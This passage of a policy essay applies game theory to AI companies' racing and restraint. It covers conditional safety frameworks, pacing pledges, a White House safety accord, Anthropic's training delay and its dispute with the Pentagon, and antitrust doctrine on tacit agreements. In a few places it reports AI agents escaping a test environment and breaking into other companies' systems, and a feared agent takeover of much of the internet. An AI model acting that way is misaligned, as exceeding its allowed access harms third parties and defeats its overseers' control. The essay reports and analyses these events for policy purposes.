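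These frameworks also contain the most explicit evidence that companies make their conduct depend on one another's. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

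The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends some of its safeguards to the whole industry. These would protect society only if all relevant developers applied them, so Google's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, Google did not list conditions it would have to meet before declining to adopt them.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its general promise to stop training unilaterally. Its original policy had committed it to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough, although by 2024 a footnote allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival was about to pass the same danger point without equivalent protection. In the revised policy, Anthropic promised to delay development if it believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic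 warned in the policy that if careful companies paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Each company has said it will keep its safeguards if others do and may lower them if others don't, which is a conditional strategy in the terms of the earlier games. Such a threat can sustain restraint, as in the repeated games, but it also means that if one company lowers its safeguards, others may follow. If several companies each promise only to stay somewhat safer than the least careful developer, that developer strongly influences how safe all of them are, much like the most reckless player in Polborn's model.

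The clauses fit better with the view that companies race because they expect their rivals to than with the view that racing benefits them whatever their rivals do. A company that intended to cut safeguards anyway would not need a condition about its rivals, though it might want one as an excuse. The clauses also mostly concern precautions, which a company can relax without training its next model any sooner.

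### The July statement and OpenAI's pause

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. A week later employees of several frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually had 1,386 signatories. They warned that AI research might soon be largely automated and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control. They also said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

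The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down, but they did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that they wanted the option to pause, not an immediate pause. The signatories included senior leaders such as Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

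The headline's "prisoner's dilemma" may be the wrong description, since a company that slows down alone can lose just as much in a trust dilemma. The tools the signatories asked for could be enough in a trust dilemma, because each company could see that the others were complying, but a prisoner's dilemma would also require penalties for not complying.

Altman said that the break-ins had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, and the company also shut down the research prototype involved. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes the pause more narrowly, as covering parts of frontier development, so its scope is uncertain. Its length is also uncertain. By the second week of September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, with large gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. Outsiders cannot tell how much the pause delayed that model, if at all.

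This pause came close to the most informative kind of event, because it began with one company's own failure. There is no sign that a competitor slowed down to match it, but competitors may have learned of the pause only once it was under way, which could explain why they didn't respond. A slowdown at Anthropic or Meta would also have been hard to interpret, because both had incidents of their own that summer and might have been reacting to those.

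### Nine hours in September

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower gains in AI capability, because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also feared that a more capable version of the agent swarm that had escaped at OpenAI could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense to him, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of that time, but he now thought an extra year or two would be well spent.

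His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

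Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and that step makes a company easier to check but does not slow it down. For the second step, Parekh reports that Amodei preferred "checkpoints". For example, a model able to break out of common test environments would need certified evidence of its alignment before release. Amodei also wanted a waiver from antitrust law, because an agreement between rivals to slow down may violate it.

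The replies came within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer formerly called xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". At 12.30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said that the details needed work.

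All three men were clearly responding to Amodei, since they referred to him by name. Musk's response was the most surprising because he had stayed out of the industry's earlier joint calls for a slowdown. But none of the replies included a date, a speed or a model that the company would hold back. Altman also said that weekend that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. He had given that interview on the Friday, before the essay appeared, so he cannot have been responding to it.

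Shared pressures may explain why everyone was ready to agree. Members of Congress were demanding action on AI with midterm elections 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that endorsing restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. An executive worried about this would have welcomed an essay like Amodei's from any competitor.

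The essay could still have worked as a public signal, like the one Schelling's mediator gave. Rivals could learn little from it about Anthropic's technology, so a change of pace straight afterwards would have suggested coordination by signal. But the mediator named a sum of money, whereas the essay didn't specify a speed, so four companies could sincerely agree to "pace the frontier" while each had a different speed in mind.

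### An accord on controls

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads or senior executives of six companies. Five of them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, develop frontier models, and the sixth, Nvidia, sells the chips. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies are to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outsider check it again, and have a board committee oversee the rest. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

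This is an explicit agreement in the ordinary sense, since the companies publicly stated and accepted a commitment. A signatory that refused outside audits would be breaking its word, and the others could fairly complain. However, the commitment does not cover the speed of development. The accord sets no limit on training and no interval between models. It creates no new legal requirements, although it mentions that laws might follow. Trump called it "morally binding". Gan's model predicts that the accord will not slow the race.

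Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On the same day, OpenAI launched products meant to let AI act more independently, including a personal assistant. This was consistent with the accord, which did not call for fewer launches. The regular meetings may matter more in the long run, because they give competitors a place to compare precautions and perhaps to learn one another's plans, which the labs in Gan's model cannot do.

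### Washington and Beijing

Amodei's plan depends on China more than its sequence of steps suggests. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese ones, because beyond that Chinese projects would pull ahead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November passage in which he put the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. With a lead that short, American companies acting alone could not safely gain the extra year or two he hoped for. They would need either a longer lead, which is one reason he wants stricter controls on chip exports, or an agreement with China.

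Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at their summit in Washington that September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Such a channel could keep either side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either side builds.

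Trump ruled out going much further. On the day the summit's results came out, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", explaining that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Three days later, on the morning of the accord, he said working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to outdo their Chinese rivals (*Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, Reuters report carried by KSL).

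His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had given a different reason earlier that month: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, Bessent's reason would no longer apply if China paused. Trump's still would, because a president who wants to keep a lead has a reason to race even against a rival that holds back, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Better inspections might therefore change Bessent's mind, but they would do little about Trump's objection. Officials choose their words for an audience, though, and either man might act differently if China made a serious offer.

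### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers thieves would need to copy it. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports Amodei's view that a "six-week delay is very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei's essay also proposed a law with five elements, including speed limits on the use of AI to improve AI.

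Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in the preceding months. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into more capable ones. Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

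Between the two essays, Anthropic had released Claude Haiku 5.5 in October and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Smaller research projects continued during the delay, and Amodei expected them to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

The AI Futures Project, whose worked example Gan used, thinks that they will make up nearly all of it. In its model, the training delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland suspects that the model somewhat understates the delay. The two claims also concern different things, since a particular Claude model might arrive a month late while researchers using existing models reach a dangerous capability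 almost on schedule.

By Lifland's estimates, the waiting periods would do more, provided that they stayed in force while AI took over research:

| Wait before a new model helps with research | Delay until AI research is fully automated | Delay until nearly all white-collar work is automated |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

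Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, similarly found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their results are not an independent check. The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, during each wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likened the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near a precipice.

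A delay at one company also delays the whole industry less than it delays that company. If Anthropic would have reached some capability a month before its closest rival but loses six weeks, the rival gets there first, and the capability appears a month later than it would have. If Anthropic would have been second, its delay does not change when the capability first appears. In either case, a longer delay would require the rival to slow down too.

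### Whether anyone has slowed because a rival did

No public evidence shows that a frontier AI company has slowed its development because a competitor did. OpenAI's pause followed its own security failure. Government orders held back releases in the summer. Anthropic's delay came eleven weeks after rivals praised its first essay, but Amodei did not present the delay as a response to anything they had done. Five days after he announced it, it was also too early to expect rivals to respond. Rojas describes OpenAI and Google as continuing to release frequently.

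The evidence that companies speed up because of one another is better, though far from complete. Altman said he would bring releases forward because of a competitor, and OpenAI moved staff after Gemini 3. Amodei concedes in his second essay that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026) goes further in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and argues that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence leads others to race.

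This imbalance could mean that companies would race regardless of what their rivals did. It could also arise because launches are public and training delays are not. Anthropic was due to begin pretraining in November and disclosed the delay on the last day of that month, so competitors had little chance to match it before then. They also had little chance to match Anthropic when it held back a chatbot in 2022.

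Breaches would be just as hard to see. A company that promised to start training in January could start in December, and one that promised to wait 14 days could quietly use its new model on the third day. News of such things gets out, but slowly. On the day of the White House accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months earlier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a delay that long can be enough to make a pacing arrangement fail.

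Embedded evaluators are the most promising remedy so far. Anthropic has begun working with them, and according to Parekh, they can publish their findings without its editorial control. The company can remove some passages for security, legal or other reasons, but the evaluators can say publicly if a removal mattered. Someone with an employee's access could probably tell whether a large training run had begun. The accord's external auditors only check that safety controls work, so a company could pass every audit while developing AI as fast as it could.

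Even full access would not settle what counts as a breach. Anthropic's 14-day wait is one of the few public commitments precise enough for a breach to be clear, and Anthropic calls it an experiment. If another company adopted the same wait, each company's evaluators could confirm that the other was keeping to it. This would be a small reciprocal step of the kind Schelling recommended.

### Who gains from a slowdown

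Some critics think the leading companies want to slow down because they would profit from it. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, that would show the campaign for a slowdown was a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who, unlike Sacks, wants stricter rules, made a related charge. He pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

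The critics' economic argument has some merit. If one company is three months ahead of another and a rule halves the speed of both, the follower needs six months to reach the leader's current level, so the leader has the better product for twice as long. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". New companies might suffer most if they had to pay for the same audits with a fraction of the revenue.

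Checkpoints would favour the leader less than a cap on speed would. If each company needs two months to show that a model is safe, both are delayed equally and a three-month gap stays the same. If the follower can reuse the leader's published methods and finish in one month, the gap shrinks to two. A leader that wanted only to protect its position would therefore prefer a cap on speed, but Amodei prefers checkpoints. He argues that companies could more easily get round limits on ingredients such as computing power. Lifland disagrees and favours caps on the computing power that companies devote to AI research.

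Anthropic responds to the charge of self-interest by saying that it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, and that it has asked for regulation for years while people accused it of hype. Amodei also opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter rules, and wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company seeking only protection would be unlikely to take either position. Mowshowitz, who follows Anthropic closely and often criticizes it, finds that it sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it hurts the company.

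A company's gain from a slowdown is poor evidence of insincerity, because companies are unlikely to keep up joint restraint unless they gain from it. Outsiders should worry about a slowdown that benefits the companies at the expense of customers and newcomers while adding little to safety.

Sacks should give Anthropic some credit by his own test, because it slowed down without waiting for a law. How much credit depends on what the delay cost the company. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks before, rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that investors punish any company that slows down.

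## Whether AI companies and militaries push in the same direction

AI companies compete with one another but supply the armed forces. Much of what the two sectors do together rests on contracts, which are explicit agreements. When Palantir delivers targeting software that the US Army ordered, the order is enough to explain the delivery. Coordination could be tacit only where no contract requires what the parties do. For example, a company might loosen its rules before anyone has placed an order, or a defence ministry might plan around models that companies have not yet built.

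Several explanations could account for such conduct, and they differ most in what they predict when one side refuses. In ordinary buying and selling, a company that rejects the buyer's terms loses only the sale, but under state pressure it loses more. If shared interests explain the conduct, each side should help the other in ways nobody has paid for, such as lobbying for a bigger defence budget. If companies and officials hold the same beliefs about China or democracy, companies should keep doing military work even when it costs them money.

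### Company rules on military use

Google decided not to renew its Project Maven contract in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against the work. It also promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. The new policy still prohibited using OpenAI's tools to develop weapons or harm people, but in December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with the weapons company Anduril on defences against drones. Google dropped its promise about weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and a colleague explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

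OpenAI changed its rules about a year and a half before its first large Pentagon award, and Google changed its own five months before a similar one, so neither company was carrying out those agreements when it changed its rules. But Google had already shared a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon since 2022, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute.

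A company that drops such a rule gains business only if the armed forces then buy, so it presumably expects them to. This is tacit coordination in the loose sense, as is a toy shop's decision to order extra stock in November because it expects parents to come in December. The loose sense covers most commerce, so we learn little about military AI in particular by applying it here.

Google's explanation is consistent with a shared belief that democracies should lead in AI, but a company that only wanted the contracts could have given the same explanation. As far as outsiders can see, Google lost no sales by changing its rules, so the change is a poor test of what the company believes.

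### Contracts, lobbying and commissions

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google to build prototype AI agents, for up to $200 million each. Other technology contracts have much higher ceilings. According to Toh and Ayoub, the Army awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $10 billion in 2025. In 2018 it had awarded Microsoft one worth up to $22 billion for headsets that combine augmented reality with AI. That partnership never produced an effective prototype, and the Army reassigned the contract to Anduril. The Army acted as an ordinary customer would by taking work away from a supplier that had failed, which is the opposite of Kurth's bail-out imperative.

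The companies also spend money on lobbying and political donations, which no contract requires. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, examines nine AI companies for which the Pentagon had earmarked more than $5.8 billion in the last fiscal year, about 0.6 per cent of its budget. Their spending on defence lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Between 2022 and 2024, the companies and their employees increased their donations to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy by about 60 per cent.

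This lobbying is some of the better evidence for shared interests, but it is ambiguous. A company may lobby for a larger military AI budget, which also helps the armed forces and its competitors, or for a larger share of the existing budget at its competitors' expense. The lobbying totals do not separate the two. The lobbying also cost only about $1 for every $750 of Pentagon work, so a supplier might find it worthwhile for its own contracts alone.

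In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new Reserve unit that advises on technology. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil, then at OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, who had left OpenAI. Michael Obadal, the under secretary of the Army, came from Anduril, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. An officer's oath is an explicit commitment, but it binds only the officer, not the employer. Such ties could help each side learn the other's plans and so make tacit coordination easier, even if nobody formed them for that purpose.

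### The January 2026 strategy

*Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a memo that Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January, orders the armed forces to become "AI-first". The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The memo lists seven projects, including drone swarms, AI agents for battle planning and a platform that gives three million personnel access to commercial models. Each project had six months to produce a first demonstration.

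The memo describes military AI as a race several times and uses the phrase "AI arms race" once, in a paragraph about software design. It says the armed forces must be able to replace components "at commercial velocity" in that race. The unclassified text refers to adversaries but never names China. It says the race is "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's private sector. A build-up that follows the pace of domestic companies would not meet Wallace's definition of an arms race.

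The most specific demand is that military users get the newest models within 30 days of public release. The Pentagon is to treat this as a primary criterion when it buys models. An official said the Pentagon had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

This rule ties the pace of military upgrades to the pace of company releases, without any agreement on how fast companies should release models. If a supplier releases a model every two months, the Pentagon has to install six a year, and if the supplier slows to one every six months, the Pentagon has to install two. The rule has less influence on the companies' pace, because it rewards a company for delivering its latest model to the Pentagon promptly, not for developing the next one sooner. Under the memo, the Pentagon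 also plans to draw on the "hundreds of billions" that private investors are already spending.

The armed forces follow the companies more than the companies follow them. This fits Scharre's idea of a contest over adoption, and a customer's desire for the latest product is enough to explain it. But the memo shows how commercial speed can make the military less cautious. It lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and it states that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". By May, during a war in which American forces were using AI-enabled warfare, the Pentagon's AI chief was telling Congress that the question was no longer whether it worked but how to extend it to over three million users (Stanley, 2026).

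The memo also required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Suppliers could then no longer forbid lawful uses. Anthropic was already negotiating over this demand.

### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a close relationship. Besides its $200 million award, Anthropic had a top-secret facility clearance, which followed 18 months of vetting. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed work that many people would expect a cautious company to refuse, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

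In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its remaining restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The two bans were only written terms, because Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor block a forbidden use.

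On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses of Claude by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He also said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without limits. Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

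Hegseth's remark about other suppliers points to a problem for any company that wants such limits. Suppose, with partly invented figures, that four companies each have a $200 million contract, and each would pay some amount to prevent the forbidden uses, whichever company's model was used. If all four insist on the limits, the Pentagon has to accept them. If only some insist, the others take over their contracts and the forbidden uses go ahead. The table shows one company's result in millions of dollars, relative to the case where all four insist.

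| The company's choice | Other three insist | Other three give in |
|---|---|---|
| Insist, if prevention is worth $300 million to it | 0 | −500 |
| Give in, if prevention is worth $300 million to it | +300 | −300 |
| Insist, if prevention is worth $700 million to it | 0 | −900 |
| Give in, if prevention is worth $700 million to it | −100 | −700 |

The companies face a prisoner's dilemma at $300 million and a trust dilemma at $700 million, with the change at $600 million, the value of the other three contracts. In both games, a company that cares only about whether the forbidden uses happen should give in once the others have. Even if all the companies refused, the Defense Production Act could have let the Pentagon override them.

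Anthropic still insisted on forbidding some uses. It may have expected the Pentagon to back down, or hoped to win favor with customers and staff. It may also have not wanted to take part in those uses itself, even if other companies did, and Amodei said that it could not "in good conscience" agree. Within hours of the Pentagon's announcement that it was cutting ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal. Both companies wanted military business but disagreed on its terms, and in an internal memo Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

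### More than a lost sale

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed in early March.

The Pentagon could have switched suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help it do so. According to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the department instead used a rarely invoked law rather than end the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. The refusal itself put at most $200 million of Pentagon work at risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic gave the courts evidence that the designation could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even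 billions of dollars. This difference is the clearest evidence of state pressure in relations between American AI companies and the armed forces.

The government says it was managing a risk. In a Pentagon memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. If officials really feared this, excluding the company was a precaution, and the harm to Anthropic was a side effect. But their conduct makes the fear hard to believe. Hegseth had threatened to declare the same company essential. On 4 March, two days after writing the memo, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and said "I think we are very close here."

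The courts have disagreed, partly because the government made two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained to the appeals court.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Law behind the designation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Blocked the designation for the time being |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Left the designation in force during the case |
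| 27 August | Federal district court in California | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Upheld the designation by two votes to one |

The different laws are only part of the explanation, because the courts also disagree about why the government acted. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them, and that this violated its freedom of speech. It also found that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The appeals court's view was that the government acted because the company refused contract terms, not because of its speech, as the title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) indicates. The appeals court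 also held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job.

This disagreement matters less to the question of state pressure than it seems to, because whichever court is right, other companies learned that they could lose more than a single contract by bargaining with the Pentagon. In the California court's view, the government punished a supplier for its opinions, while the appeals court's view is that the government may treat a supplier's refusal of its terms as a reason to exclude it on security grounds. That court's ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will.

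Four technology trade groups filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and so did employees of OpenAI and Google, in a personal capacity. The trade groups' members could face the same treatment, so their support fits their interests. The employees' support is better evidence of conviction because they were helping a competitor of their employers.

### Customers who kept buying

Even the armed forces did not fully apply the ban. In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by 1 September, or risk all their Pentagon business. Within a month the contractors heard that they could disregard the order for now. According to ChinaTechNews, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, went on using Anthropic's Mythos model. Senior officials there argued that repairing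 weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be much harder without it, and one former official said that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament". NSA officials were also testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks.

The NSA is part of the department that declared Anthropic a risk. Its behaviour is easiest to explain as ordinary demand for a product that worked better than the alternatives, strengthened by fear of what rivals might do with similar models. It also shows that different parts of the military can have different aims, since Hegseth wanted suppliers to accept his terms and the NSA wanted the model.

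### The request to pause cryptography research

In late 2026 the NSA reportedly wanted AI companies to slow their work on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress in this area. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies complied.

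In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had promptly reported them to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Three days later, the NSA said it was not slowing AI and disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026).

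If the reports are right, the government wanted companies to move quickly in January but wanted restraint on one subject by the end of the year. This fits poorly with the idea that companies and the security services always gain from going faster together. It is consistent with a narrower shared interest in staying ahead of China, because either pausing or rushing research can serve that aim, depending on how easily a rival could steal the results.

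The companies and the government discussed disclosure directly, and two rival companies agreed on a public text, so none of this coordination was tacit. Outsiders know about the discussions only because participants, or people close to them, chose to reveal them. VandeHei also reports that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". If such requests are common, officials may have caused more of the companies' matching delays than the two they reportedly forced in the summer. It is hard to tell how free a company is to refuse such a request, but a company considering refusal would have Anthropic's designation in mind.

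### Military-civil fusion in China

The Chinese state explicitly directs companies and the military to work together. Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 the Communist Party set up a commission, with him as chairman, to oversee it. The policy aims to move technology, skilled people and facilities between civilian and military work. If Chinese companies help the military, it could be because both are following the same instruction, even if they don't tacitly coordinate or share an interest.

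Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that American officials tended to describe the policy's aims as if China had already achieved them. Many private companies had little to do with the army, and the defence sector was hard for newcomers to enter.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have studied what China's military buys. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy examined 343 contracts for AI equipment from 2020. Most suppliers were private technology companies, not state-owned arms makers. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou examined nearly 3,000 contract award notices from 2023 and 2024. Large state-owned defence groups were still the leading suppliers, but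 nearly three quarters of the organisations that won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership.

These figures suggest that the army can draw on a wide range of civilian suppliers, which is the policy's aim. They are weaker evidence that the policy is the reason, because an army that wants good software has to buy it from the companies that make it, and the notices record purchases, not orders from the Party. Researchers would need comparable records from before 2015 to isolate the policy's effect. The notices also leave out secret contracts, which probably go more often to the state-owned groups.

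Militaries can sometimes use commercial AI without any policy or purchase. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to the Chinese army had built an intelligence tool on a version of Llama, a model whose weights Meta had published. Meta said its licence prohibited this. A few days later it opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. A company that publishes its model's weights can therefore speed up AI development in both militaries, even though it has an agreement with only one of them.

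The United States has no equivalent of the Party's commission, but its government came closer to giving orders in 2026. Its demand for "any lawful use" applies to all suppliers, and it threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to comply. But Anthropic was able to sue the defence secretary. It won in one court and lost in another, and kept supplying the NSA in the meantime. A Chinese developer that refused the army's terms would be far less likely to get a court to hear its case.

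## When the law treats parallel conduct as an agreement

Rivals that agree to limit competition can face criminal charges and large damages, which they usually avoid if they merely behave alike, so judges have had to decide what counts as an agreement. Their rulings offer a working definition of coordination, though judges developed it for companies, not armies.

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act (1890) bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. A company acting alone can't violate it, although another section covers monopolists. The Supreme Court has long read section 1 as banning only unreasonable restraints, so a plaintiff has to show that companies agreed and that their agreement was unreasonable. Courts condemn price fixing between competitors without further inquiry. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against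 the benefits to it.

### Three Supreme Court cases

In 1934 the manager of two affiliated Texas cinema chains sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients. He demanded that they stop supplying their best films to second-run cinemas that charged less than 25 cents in the evening or showed the films in double features. The distributors largely complied, though nobody found any direct communication among them.

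In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court upheld a finding that the distributors had agreed with one another. Each knew that the others had received the same demand. A distributor that imposed the terms alone risked losing business, but all could profit by acting together, much as in a trust dilemma. The terms also broke sharply with past practice, and the distributors did not call as witnesses the executives who could have denied an agreement. The Court added that, even without a prior agreement, it was enough that the distributors took part "knowing that concerted action was contemplated and invited".

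*Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) had the opposite outcome. A suburban cinema in Baltimore asked several distributors for new films, and they all refused because they reserved those films for downtown cinemas. Lawyers call it "conscious parallelism" when firms knowingly act alike. The suburban cinema's drawing area was less than a tenth of a downtown cinema's, so each distributor had a reason to refuse regardless of what the others did. The jury found no agreement, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict, holding that parallel behaviour can be evidence of an agreement but does not prove one.

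In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. One chief executive had said publicly that entering a neighbour's territory might earn a quick dollar, "but that doesn't make it right". The Court dismissed the case at the outset because the complaint contained too few facts to make an agreement plausible. The companies had long held monopolies and might simply have been "sitting tight, expecting their neighbors to do the same thing".

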